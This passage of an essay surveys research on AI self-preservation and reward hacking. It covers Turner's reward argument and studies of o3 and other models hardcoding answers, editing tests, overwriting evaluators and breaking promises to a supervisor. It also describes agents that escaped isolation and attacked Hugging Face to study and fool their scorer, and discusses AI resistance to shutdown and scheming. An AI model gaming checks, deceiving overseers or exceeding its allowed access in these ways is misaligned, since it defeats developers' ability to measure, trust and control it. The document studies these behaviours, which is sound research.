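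He also thinks better information wouldn't quickly fix this. Two people can't become friends because someone instructs them to, and nobody can learn kung fu by downloading it. Sahil predicts that someone who tried would suffer sudden kung-fu seizures or movements that felt disconnected from them. Groundless' *Research* page describes a recorded conversation in which Sahil and Demski imagine phoning someone inside a simulation to tell them where they are. Sahil argues that the news might not sink in, because the person is absorbed in the world they live in. According to the page, Demski "remains unconvinced".

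### Demski's doubts

Demski thinks the copy's concerns would need only a little repair, and he sees no argument yet for why skilled self-preservation should take AIs especially long to develop. He also questions the comparison with people who can't feel pain. They may get hurt because they don't know they are injured, which would be a lack of information rather than motivation. A reliable injury alarm would help distinguish the two explanations, since someone who lacked only information would respond to it.

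Everyday examples support both men. Smokers can read the warning on the packet and carry on smoking, but someone who hears about a gas leak usually leaves the house at once. The copied person seems more like the one who hears about the gas leak. They already want to live, so once they believe that the processor keeps them alive, they have a strong reason to worry about it.

Unlike the copied mind, a language model may have no wish to survive that the new information could redirect. This supports Sahil's argument, but developers could create such a wish, even by accident. One commenter suggested giving an AI signals about its processor temperature and battery, and training it on tasks where those signals matter. The AI would then care about its hardware in the same functional sense as the copy cares about its simulated temperature.

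Self-protection may also require less contact with hardware than the bedroom example suggests. A program can survive the loss of its computer if a copy is running elsewhere. To protect itself, an AI might mainly need to copy files, get passwords and rent computing time. Developers already train AIs to do similar things for ordinary work.

### A planner that doesn't need to care

Even if Sahil is right about self-protection, an AI might be very dangerous without it. A commenter on *What, if not agency?* pointed out that people aren't perfectly integrated either. For example, they fear death, but few demand research into ageing. The first superintelligent AIs might be visibly less integrated than people and still be "ruthless optimizers compared to us".

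*Questioning Computationalism* contains an imaginary debate between a defender of views like Sahil's and a computationalist, who gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile has no concern for its own body, and it can't learn from a hit because the hit destroys it. It still reaches its target by following a proxy, heat. The computationalist adds that people also have to rely on proxies when they give to charity, since they rarely see the results.

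The other side replies that anyone who relies on indirect signs can't correct a mistake about those signs. For example, a donor might be wrong about how to judge charities in general. The computationalist says the donor can take this risk into account and pay for better information when it is worth the cost.

This exchange leaves Sahil's view with a problem. Relying on a proxy without direct contact makes a system likely to go wrong by its designers' standards, but the system can still be dangerous, as when a missile follows the wrong source of heat and explodes.

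The problem is worse with a capable planner. An AI that optimises only a fixed metric will resist being turned off if it predicts that the interruption would lower its score, just as the reading agent guards its reward channel. It then cares about its hardware in the behavioural sense, even if it feels nothing about it.

Sahil could answer that predicting this isn't the same as being moved by it, as with his example of people who can't feel pain. But an ideal planner like AIXI always takes the action it expects to score highest, so it can't know what to do and fail to do it. His answer works only if trained AIs won't be much like ideal planners. The old model in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests gives him some support, because it skipped a measurement it had itself recommended. But developers have a strong reason to remove this fault, since an AI that knows the next step and doesn't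 take it will fail at long tasks. Training that rewards finishing such tasks should therefore make AIs act on their own conclusions more reliably, including conclusions about avoiding shutdown.

In Sahil's view, poor integration makes an AI bad at protecting itself but also indifferent to people. Whether such an AI is safer depends on how much self-protection a catastrophe requires. An AI would probably need a lot to hold power for years against human resistance, but it might need none to release a dangerous virus while pursuing some other goal.

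### What would count against the prediction

In a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's o1 model exploited a flaw in Docker, a program for running software in isolation. Sahil called this impressive, but the challenge was explicitly about exploiting flaws, so the prompt may have cued the behaviour. To that extent, he wrote, it is "zero evidence" that the model has a drive towards autonomy. He could raise a similar objection to evidence from the agents that broke into an outside company during a hacking evaluation in July 2026.

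He also warns that AIs may use words much as people do in familiar situations and very strangely elsewhere. His caution is reasonable, but critics need to know what he would accept as evidence against his view. If he could dismiss every sign of self-protection as imitation or a response to a prompt, no behaviour could count against it.

Stronger evidence would come from an AI that protects itself when nobody has asked it to and no task requires it, such as between jobs or at the expense of a job. An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish a report may only be trying to finish the report, or following instructions too rigidly.

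Researchers could investigate the dispute about telling by experiment, using an AI that has already shown some wish to keep running. They could move it to a computer that will fail when a certain disk fills up, mention this once in a long briefing, and then give the AI absorbing work that ends before the failure is due. Sahil's view suggests that the AI could explain the danger if asked but would probably let the disk fill, while Demski's suggests that it would clear the disk. If one sentence or a little training were enough in many such cases, integration would be easier than Sahil thinks.

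The claim about timing is harder to test, because a footnote in *What, if not agency?* says the slow development of full agency could take months, years or decades. The claim that self-protection lags behind other abilities is easier to test. It would count against Sahil if AIs improved at both at about the same rate.

Another commenter suggested more simply that language models accept shutdown so easily because they pursue very short-term aims. Avoiding shutdown makes sense mainly for systems with goals about the distant future. If this is right, AIs that pursue longer-term goals should start to resist shutdown even if their contact with their own hardware is no better. But Sahil's view predicts that their resistance would remain clumsy until that contact improved.

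### Two other accounts of care

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also thought that caring involves more than wanting, but he looked for the difference inside the person. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he observed that a desire can last for only a moment, while caring has to persist and guide what someone does over time. A person can also have a desire and want to be rid of it, as an unwilling drug addict does. But someone who cares about a thing wants to go on caring about it, and would try to sustain that concern if it started to fade.

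For Frankfurt, caring about something includes a commitment to keep caring about it. Most parents would refuse a pill that ended their love for their child, even with a guarantee that somebody else would look after the child slightly better. An agent that scores plans on a metric lacks this commitment, though it may appear to have it, as the diamond-making world agent did when it left its utility function alone. That agent would give up its interest in diamonds at once if doing so produced one more diamond. Frankfurt's account doesn't require Sahil's working contact, however, so the copied person could be fully committed to their wish to live while the processor overheated.

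In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski, Solomonova and colleagues (2022) describe care in living things generally as a concern to relieve stress, roughly the gap between how things are and how they ought to be. A bacterium is concerned only with its immediate surroundings, whereas a person can worry about what will happen after their own death. They argue that care drives intelligence, because a being that takes on a wider range of problems needs greater abilities to solve them. Their ideal is the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition, who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life.

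Closing a gap resembles improving a score, so this account is closer to planning by a metric than Frankfurt's is. It differs from planning by a fixed metric mainly in that the range of concerns can grow as the being discovers others whose stress it could relieve, whereas with a fixed metric what counts is set in advance. But a wide range isn't enough to make concern benevolent, since a paperclip maximiser could have plans for the whole galaxy and still value only paperclips. If care drives intelligence, as in this account, an AI without care should eventually stop improving, whereas Sahil expects AIs to become extremely capable while their care for themselves and for people lags behind.

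## Language models that cheat on coding tests

Developers train language models to program by giving them coding tasks and running automatic tests on their code. The target is a program that works, and the metric is whether it passes the tests. A model can pass without meeting the target. If a test checks that a function returns 120 when given 5, the model can *hardcode* the answer by writing a function that returns 120 for that input without calculating it. It can also edit the test file so that every test passes.

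Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, which suggests that the model is trying to get reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that rewarding a system during training doesn't by definition make it want reward. He thought the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal confused what the training process does with what the trained system is trying to do.

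### What one reward does

Suppose a model hardcodes on 5% of its attempts at some kind of task and otherwise tries to solve it. Turner had in mind *policy-gradient* training, which makes a rewarded action more likely the next time. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, but we can let a single number θ control its tendency to hardcode:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A 5% chance corresponds to θ = −2.94. After each attempt, training changes θ by

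step size × reward × slope

where the slope is how fast the log probability of what the model just did rises with θ. It is 1 − P if the model hardcoded and −P if it tried to solve the task.

Let the reward be 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and let the step size be 1, which is far larger than developers would use. If the model hardcodes and passes, θ rises by 0.95 and the chance of hardcoding goes from 5% to 12%. If it passes with a real solution, θ falls by 0.05 and the chance drops to 4.8%. Averaged over many attempts, the push towards hardcoding is

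step size × P(1 − P) × (pass rate when hardcoding − pass rate when solving)

If hardcoding and real attempts pass equally often, training favours neither. If hardcoding always passes and real attempts pass 40% of the time, hardcoding becomes more common. Hard tasks with tests that are easy to game can therefore teach a model to cheat, even if it did not start with the goal of passing tests.

The reward is only a multiplier in this calculation. The model doesn't receive it as an input, and the update contains no instruction to seek it. In a real network, the update strengthens whatever calculations produced the action. One model might hardcode answers out of a simple habit of returning the expected output whenever it can see it. Another might work out what the grader will check and write code to pass those checks. The same reward would strengthen the habit in the first model and the reasoning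 about graders in the second.

Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of noticing and collecting rubbish. If the robot cares about rubbish and later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead. Similarly, the diamond-making world agent left its utility function alone.

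An obvious objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, and the selection doesn't determine which of the three the agent wants.

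Another objection comes from theorems showing that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thought these theorems proved too much, because applied to people they would imply that anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough must end up crossing the world to get it. The theorems assume that the learner explores far more thoroughly than any sensible learner would.

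### Training that misses its objective

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also denies that training delivers a system that satisfies its stated objective. It calls the belief that training does so the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, and lists three errors that defeat it:

- *Approximation error*: no network of the chosen size and design can represent the best possible solution.
- *Estimation error*: the developers have only a limited sample of the situations the system will meet.
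- *Optimisation error*: training stops before it finds the best network for that sample.

The gap between the trained model's performance and the best possible performance is the sum of the three errors. The paper treats each error as zero or more, which isn't quite right for optimisation error, because stopping training early sometimes makes a network better on new cases. But the paper's conclusion still holds, because the total gap can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero.

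Estimation error matters most for a model that cheats. In the paper's example, a program learns to recognise insects from photographs in which they usually sit on leaves, then fails when they appear on other backgrounds. Similarly, if passing the tests and helping the user nearly always went together in training, the training data don't determine which one the model will pursue when they conflict.

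This undermines both the claim that a model must want reward because its developers trained it on reward and the claim that it must want working software because that is what they intended. But falling short of an objective is weak evidence about motive. A model that gets less than the maximum reward may still have been aiming for it, just as a chess player who loses may still have been trying to win.

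### Systems that plan for reward

Some systems do aim at reward because of how they work. A *model-based* agent can choose whichever action it predicts will bring the most reward, as AIXI does. If such an agent compared a thousand possible programs by their predicted test results, it would choose one with hardcoded answers whenever it expected that program to score highest.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, says that the writer Gwern raised this objection and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a system to act without building in a search for reward. He had always accepted that AIXI would pursue reward. He suspected that whether a system pursues reward depends on how much of its computation is search when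 it acts.

By that standard, today's *reasoning models* are hard to classify. Developers train them with policy-gradient methods, but before acting they may write thousands of words comparing approaches. This is a kind of search, and its results depend on how the model judges the approaches. It might judge them by what the user wants, whether they pass the tests or what the grader will think, and the training method doesn't settle which.

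Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. He had thought that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started thinking about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet have learned that reward existed. People, for instance, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. In 2025, he wrote that he hadn't understood how much language models learn before reinforcement learning starts. Their earlier training text covers rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so on its first coding task, a model might reason about what the grader will check. If that reasoning leads to a pass, the update will strengthen it.

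### Gaming a specification or chasing a reward

Turner withdrew the argument in a 2025 follow-up to his essay, which he wrote because people kept asking whether reward hacking in language models had proved him wrong. He answered that the term covers both specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers, and *reward optimisation*, in which a system chooses actions because they raise the reward signal itself. For example, it might overwrite its reward function to return the largest possible number, or search for whatever text its reward model rates highest. His essay had been about reward optimisation, and he thought almost all the behaviour researchers had observed was specification gaming.

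Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. This is close to the behavioural sense of caring, because he says a system can qualify without containing any representation of reward.

One commenter described an AI that was told to make a program run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer so that it would always report zero. This looks like an attack on the reward, but another commenter replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function itself. The same question arises when a model edits the tests. Whether this is tampering depends on what one counts as part of the reward function, and classifying it wouldn't explain why the model did it.

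Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the motive either. Turner gives four interpretations of a model that writes that it should do something to get higher reward:

1. It is speaking loosely, and "reward" just means doing well.
2. It is imitating text it has read, in which AIs reason about reward.
3. It wants reward as a means to something else, as an employee might want a good review in order to keep her job.
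4. It values reward for its own sake.

Only the last is what his essay argued against.

His main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Anthropic published in 2024 using a model that is now very old. Anthropic trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The model then had a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, while Anthropic counted 45 in 32,768, and both rates are well below 1%. In 7 of the 45 cases, the model also tried to hide the change.

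So learning to game small things rarely led this model to tamper with its reward. The result can't show whether the model had no interest in reward, didn't notice the opportunity or thought that tampering was wrong. As Turner acknowledges, it also provides no evidence about a system that chooses its actions for the sake of reward but leaves the reward code alone.

### Cheating on purpose

A language model is more likely to know what its designers want than the boat that circled in CoastRunners, which couldn't have known that it was meant to finish the race. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes cheating by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned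 that. It also disabled the command that the scorer used to measure running time. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave a perfect score.

After o3 proposed the first of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

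METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 attempts for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results:

| Added to the task | Attempts in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
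| The program will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each attempt accounts for five percentage points, so the differences could easily be chance. But the model planned to cheat in most attempts, whichever instruction it was given.

This behaviour was much more common on some tasks than others. On a large set of general software tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in only 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the scoring code for RE-Bench tasks, which made the scorer easier to exploit and may have made the model more likely to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar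 way.

Another group repeated the comparison in four short scenarios. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* reports that o3 cheated by far the most of five models, often after being told not to, although the judge was a language model working from a single prompt.

The "no" answers rule out misunderstanding as an explanation for that particular cheat, but they don't show that o3 wanted reward. METR's tests offered no reward, since a high score had no effect on the model. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that a system keeps acting after its training ends but no longer learns from reward, whereas people act and learn at the same time. So o3's tendency to cheat must have come from training. The model might have a habit of looking for shortcuts in scoring code, it might want the tests to pass, or it might want a grader's approval and mistake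 the evaluation for more training. METR adds that the model might see some tasks as a game in which clever tricks are welcome.

Newer models still cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model gamed its instructions at a noticeable rate in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate. The policy-gradient arithmetic would lead one to expect this increase whether training strengthens habits or motives, so the increase doesn't show which of them is responsible.

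Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite. In an audit by the software company Cursor, an AI reviewer judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions to a set of coding problems came from finding a known answer instead of working one out.

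Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR measures ability by *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. According to Rogero, METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. The model had cheated by hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. This took planning, so it is hard to explain as a simple habit like returning a visible answer. But the secret tests would be just as useful to a model that wanted to finish the task by any means as to one that wanted a high grade.

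### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, then tested how it behaved in other situations. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, although nobody had rewarded any of these. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour in casual conversation but not on more complex tasks.

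The researchers then told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but this led to less deception and sabotage than before.

This is some of the best evidence for Turner's account of what reward does. The cheating and the reward were the same in both versions, so if reward alone determined what a model came to want, the instruction should have made little difference. But a policy-gradient update strengthens the calculations behind an action, and these could differ between the two versions. A model that cheats without permission has to disregard what it thinks people want, whereas one that cheats with permission is doing as it was told. Permitting a model to cheat during its training changed how it behaved elsewhere, but in METR's test, forbidding o3 to cheat after its training did almost nothing.

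The study gives less evidence about why the model in the first version behaved as it did. It could have come to value reward and sabotaged research that might expose its cheating. It could equally have learned from its training text that an AI that cheats is a bad AI, and then behaved like one in general. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why inoculation works and that later research has found gaps in it.

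*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the idea further by proposing to deliberately give a model a drive to score well on the current task by the criteria the user describes. If training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this fairly harmless drive rather than something worse, as a spillway carries floodwater safely past a dam. A user who wanted honest work could, in principle, say that only honest work scores well. This drive would be a mild form of the motive that Turner warned against in grader-optimisers. The researchers chose it because they expect training to push models towards something similar anyway.

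### Setting the grader against the user

To find out whether a model is serving the user or the grader, researchers need a case in which the user's request and the grader's reward call for different answers. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very simple case, in which the instructions specify one kind of number but a stray line of data suggests that a different kind will earn reward. The researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different points during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

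The later version followed the hint more often than either the earlier one or the o3 that OpenAI released. It followed hints about a "score" or a "grade" as well as a "reward", but not hints that named something undesirable, such as a "cost" or a "loss". This counts against the idea that the model was simply obeying whatever stood out in the prompt. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the model deciphered and followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even after the instructions said that doing so would be misaligned, and after a warning that a person would read its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it decided that the warning was a bluff.

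A weakness of a test like this is that the model can see it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found models that sided with the user because they guessed that the test's graders would reward it. Such a model would look loyal to the user while doing what its graders wanted.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed instead of what it read in the prompt. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of meetings, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. One set described a grader that rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, and users who prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents that said the reverse. Then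 they gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A gap of 100 points would mean that the model always does what it thinks the grader wants, and a gap of −100 would mean that it always sides with users. A model with a fixed habit would score 0. The documents had to describe graders and users as having conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that read about only one party's preference often inferred that everybody else shared it. A model that did what the grader wanted could therefore have been trying to please users.

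To check the method, they trained three models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader.

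They then tested four versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

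Another experiment used two sets of documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

| | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
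|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the other when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. In one attempt, it recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that it should complete the task because of how graders usually score it. It went on to make the promise and break it. The model showed a similar pattern in a second test, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

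Training that specifically rewarded cheating also had a large effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, stresses that cheating and reward-seeking can still occur separately. A model may always skip difficult tests out of habit, while a model that cares only about its grader may behave perfectly if it believes that the grader wants it to.

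Unlike METR's results, these show that the late version of o3 acted, in at least some situations, on what it thought the grader would favour. A habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader, and a model that served its developers would not break a promise because the grader favoured doing so. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the fake documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody noticed. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked.

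The experiments don't show why the model wanted to satisfy the grader. It might have valued approval in itself or wanted it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between these two motives. The difference could matter a great deal, because a model that wants approval only as a means has no reason to behave once its graders lose their power over it.

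In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that the late version of o3 must have had few goals beyond immediate reward, because a model with secret long-term plans would be foolish to reveal its misalignment by following such an obvious hint. One of the researchers replied that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that being caught would have consequences. It might have reasoned, correctly, that developers don't retrain a model from scratch just because it misbehaved in a toy test. The researcher doubted that this model had long-term plans, since it wasn't capable enough, but thought that nobody could rule them out from its behaviour.

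*Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* offers a less sinister reading of earlier results from the same version of o3. People who volunteer for psychology experiments often guess what the experimenter hopes to see and then provide it. A language model has read about graders and safety tests, so it can do the same, and training strengthens the guessing whenever it earns reward. This explanation doesn't require the model to have misaligned goals. But if the model lies because it guesses that the experimenter wants it to, the lie may do just as much harm.

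### Turner's prediction

Turner had become less confident by 2025 that models would not pursue reward. Besides knowing what reward is before this training starts, language models have read many stories in which clever AIs chase it, and may come to act the part. He also thought that it would be easy to give a model this goal on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to seek reward. He still predicted that reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimiser by accident. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a system that met three conditions:

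1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without a higher reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task.
2. It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

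None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions. The late version of o3 comes closest. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant giving up the task. But an honest model would also keep its promise, and the early version did so 76% of the time. The researchers tested this on only two tasks, and the model didn't try to alter how anyone calculated its reward. METR's o3 did replace an evaluator, which arguably meets the third condition, but METR hadn't offered it a choice between reward and a finished task.

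The third condition makes the prediction harder to refute than it might appear. A model could care only about its grader's opinion, and lie to its developers whenever the grader rated lies higher, without ever tampering with the reward signal. Turner would still be right, even though the developers couldn't trust the model. He made a second, stricter prediction about where such a motive would come from. To refute it, someone would also have to show that the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and not from stories about bad AIs, for instance by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI.

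### Fitness-seekers

A commenter on Turner's follow-up agreed that pure reward optimisers had not appeared, but thought that models like o3 were moving part of the way towards them. In the commenter's view, o3 wants to "solve the task", but its idea of solving a task includes tampering with tests, which makes it closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. The commenter thought o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its reward if it could, and might want to solve tasks only in certain kinds of coding work. If the trend continued, the commenter expected some capable AIs to become at least partial *fitness-seekers*, and thought this would make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimisation.

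A fitness-seeker, a term borrowed from evolution, is an AI that wants something close to whatever makes training favour it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward for what it is doing now, and argues that several related motives are at least as plausible. For example, an AI might want to be the kind of model that developers deploy and rely on. It would then have a reason to hide its cheating from developers, while a model that wanted only the current reward might not bother.

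This makes Turner's question less of a choice between two answers. Training can strengthen, in the same model, a habit, an interest in passing tests, an interest in graders and a wish to help the user, and different ones can guide its behaviour in different situations. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does to some degree in some settings, not as a trait it has or lacks.

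The danger of this cheating depends partly on how easily people can see it. METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly harmless, because the models openly described what they were doing and the programs usually failed in obvious ways. It worried more about attempts to fix the problem, because developers who punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests repairing the scoring code instead, so that the cheat stops working. It also expected cheating to damage AI safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because progress in capability is easier to measure and so harder to fake.

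Another problem is that a model that cares about its grader will do well on any safety test whose graders it understands. Someone who tested only the late version of o3 that believed its grader was honest would have seen it break 9% of its promises and might have called it fairly trustworthy.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, compares fitness-seekers with *schemers*, AIs that behave well in order to gain power for some long-term goal. A schemer needs control of the world's resources to get what it wants, and its copies all work towards the same goal. Copies of a reward-seeker each want reward for their own current task, so they have less reason to conspire, and developers could satisfy many of them with few resources. The article therefore considers fitness-seekers much safer than schemers, but it also considers them more likely to arise and warns that they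 could cause some of the same catastrophes. It expects fitness-seekers far more intelligent than people to pose an enormous risk of loss of control, because a system that wants approval no longer needs to earn that approval once it can overpower its graders.

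## The agents that broke in to study their scorer

The models that METR caught cheating in 2025 did little harm outside their tests. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

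### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could do this, so it ran the test with some safeguards switched off. The target was a true measure of skill, and the metric was whether the agent submitted the right flag. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other method would fail.

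Some of the tasks seem impossible, because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and let some of them run for days. It had meant to isolate them, but on 8 July some found a way to leave messages for others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

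Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned".

The agents spent days trying to fool a second scorer, but OpenAI didn't use one. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could therefore have got a perfect score by simply handing in the flags.

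That effort led some of them to Hugging Face in search of records of other ExploitGym runs. About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production systems, gained administrator-level access to others, and downloaded four private collections of code. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

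The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

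### The scorer or the answers

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys. Their best evidence is that the agents could already produce the right flag but expected to be failed for submitting it, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. They lacked a way to make the flag look honestly obtained, and work on that problem accounted for most of the activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

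The investigators also had an AI reviewer read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new arrivals, and list every motive the agents gave. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, while 21 wanted to help other agents. Asked for one main motive per agent, the reviewer chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

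So most of these agents wanted both, and the finding depends on which they wanted more. A record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate. They had no time to check the reviewer's labels carefully and say only that the attack "seemed" to be motivated by studying the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful. The argument from what the agents already had is stronger than the count of motives, because it doesn't depend on how a reviewer labelled a few lines of reasoning. That argument is weaker for agents that had not yet seen their flag and whose tasks were possible, since an honest solution would still have helped them.

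OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had reported much the same a month earlier. OpenAI also describes agents trying to trick the evaluator by altering their records, so its report largely agrees with the joint report from METR and Redwood Research about what happened. The two reports differ about which aim led the agents to Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

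How to prevent such an attack depends on what the agents wanted. Keeping answers out of reach would help if they wanted the answers. If they wanted to understand the scorer, an accurate description of it might have prevented the attack, but only because the agents would have cheated by handing in the flags instead.

### Three explanations

The agents studied the scorer in order to pass, but neither report establishes why they wanted to pass. They clearly cared about passing in the behavioural sense, since they kept looking for ways round whatever stopped them. Three explanations of their motive predict different things about what else they would have done.

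| Explanation | What else the agents should have done |
|---|---|
| They wanted a high score | Protected their own scores and accepted any pass they could get |
| They wanted to complete the task and took the scorer to define it | Tried honest solutions first and cheated mainly when these failed |
| The setting set off habits from training | Behaved in similar ways during training, and continued even when it didn't help them |

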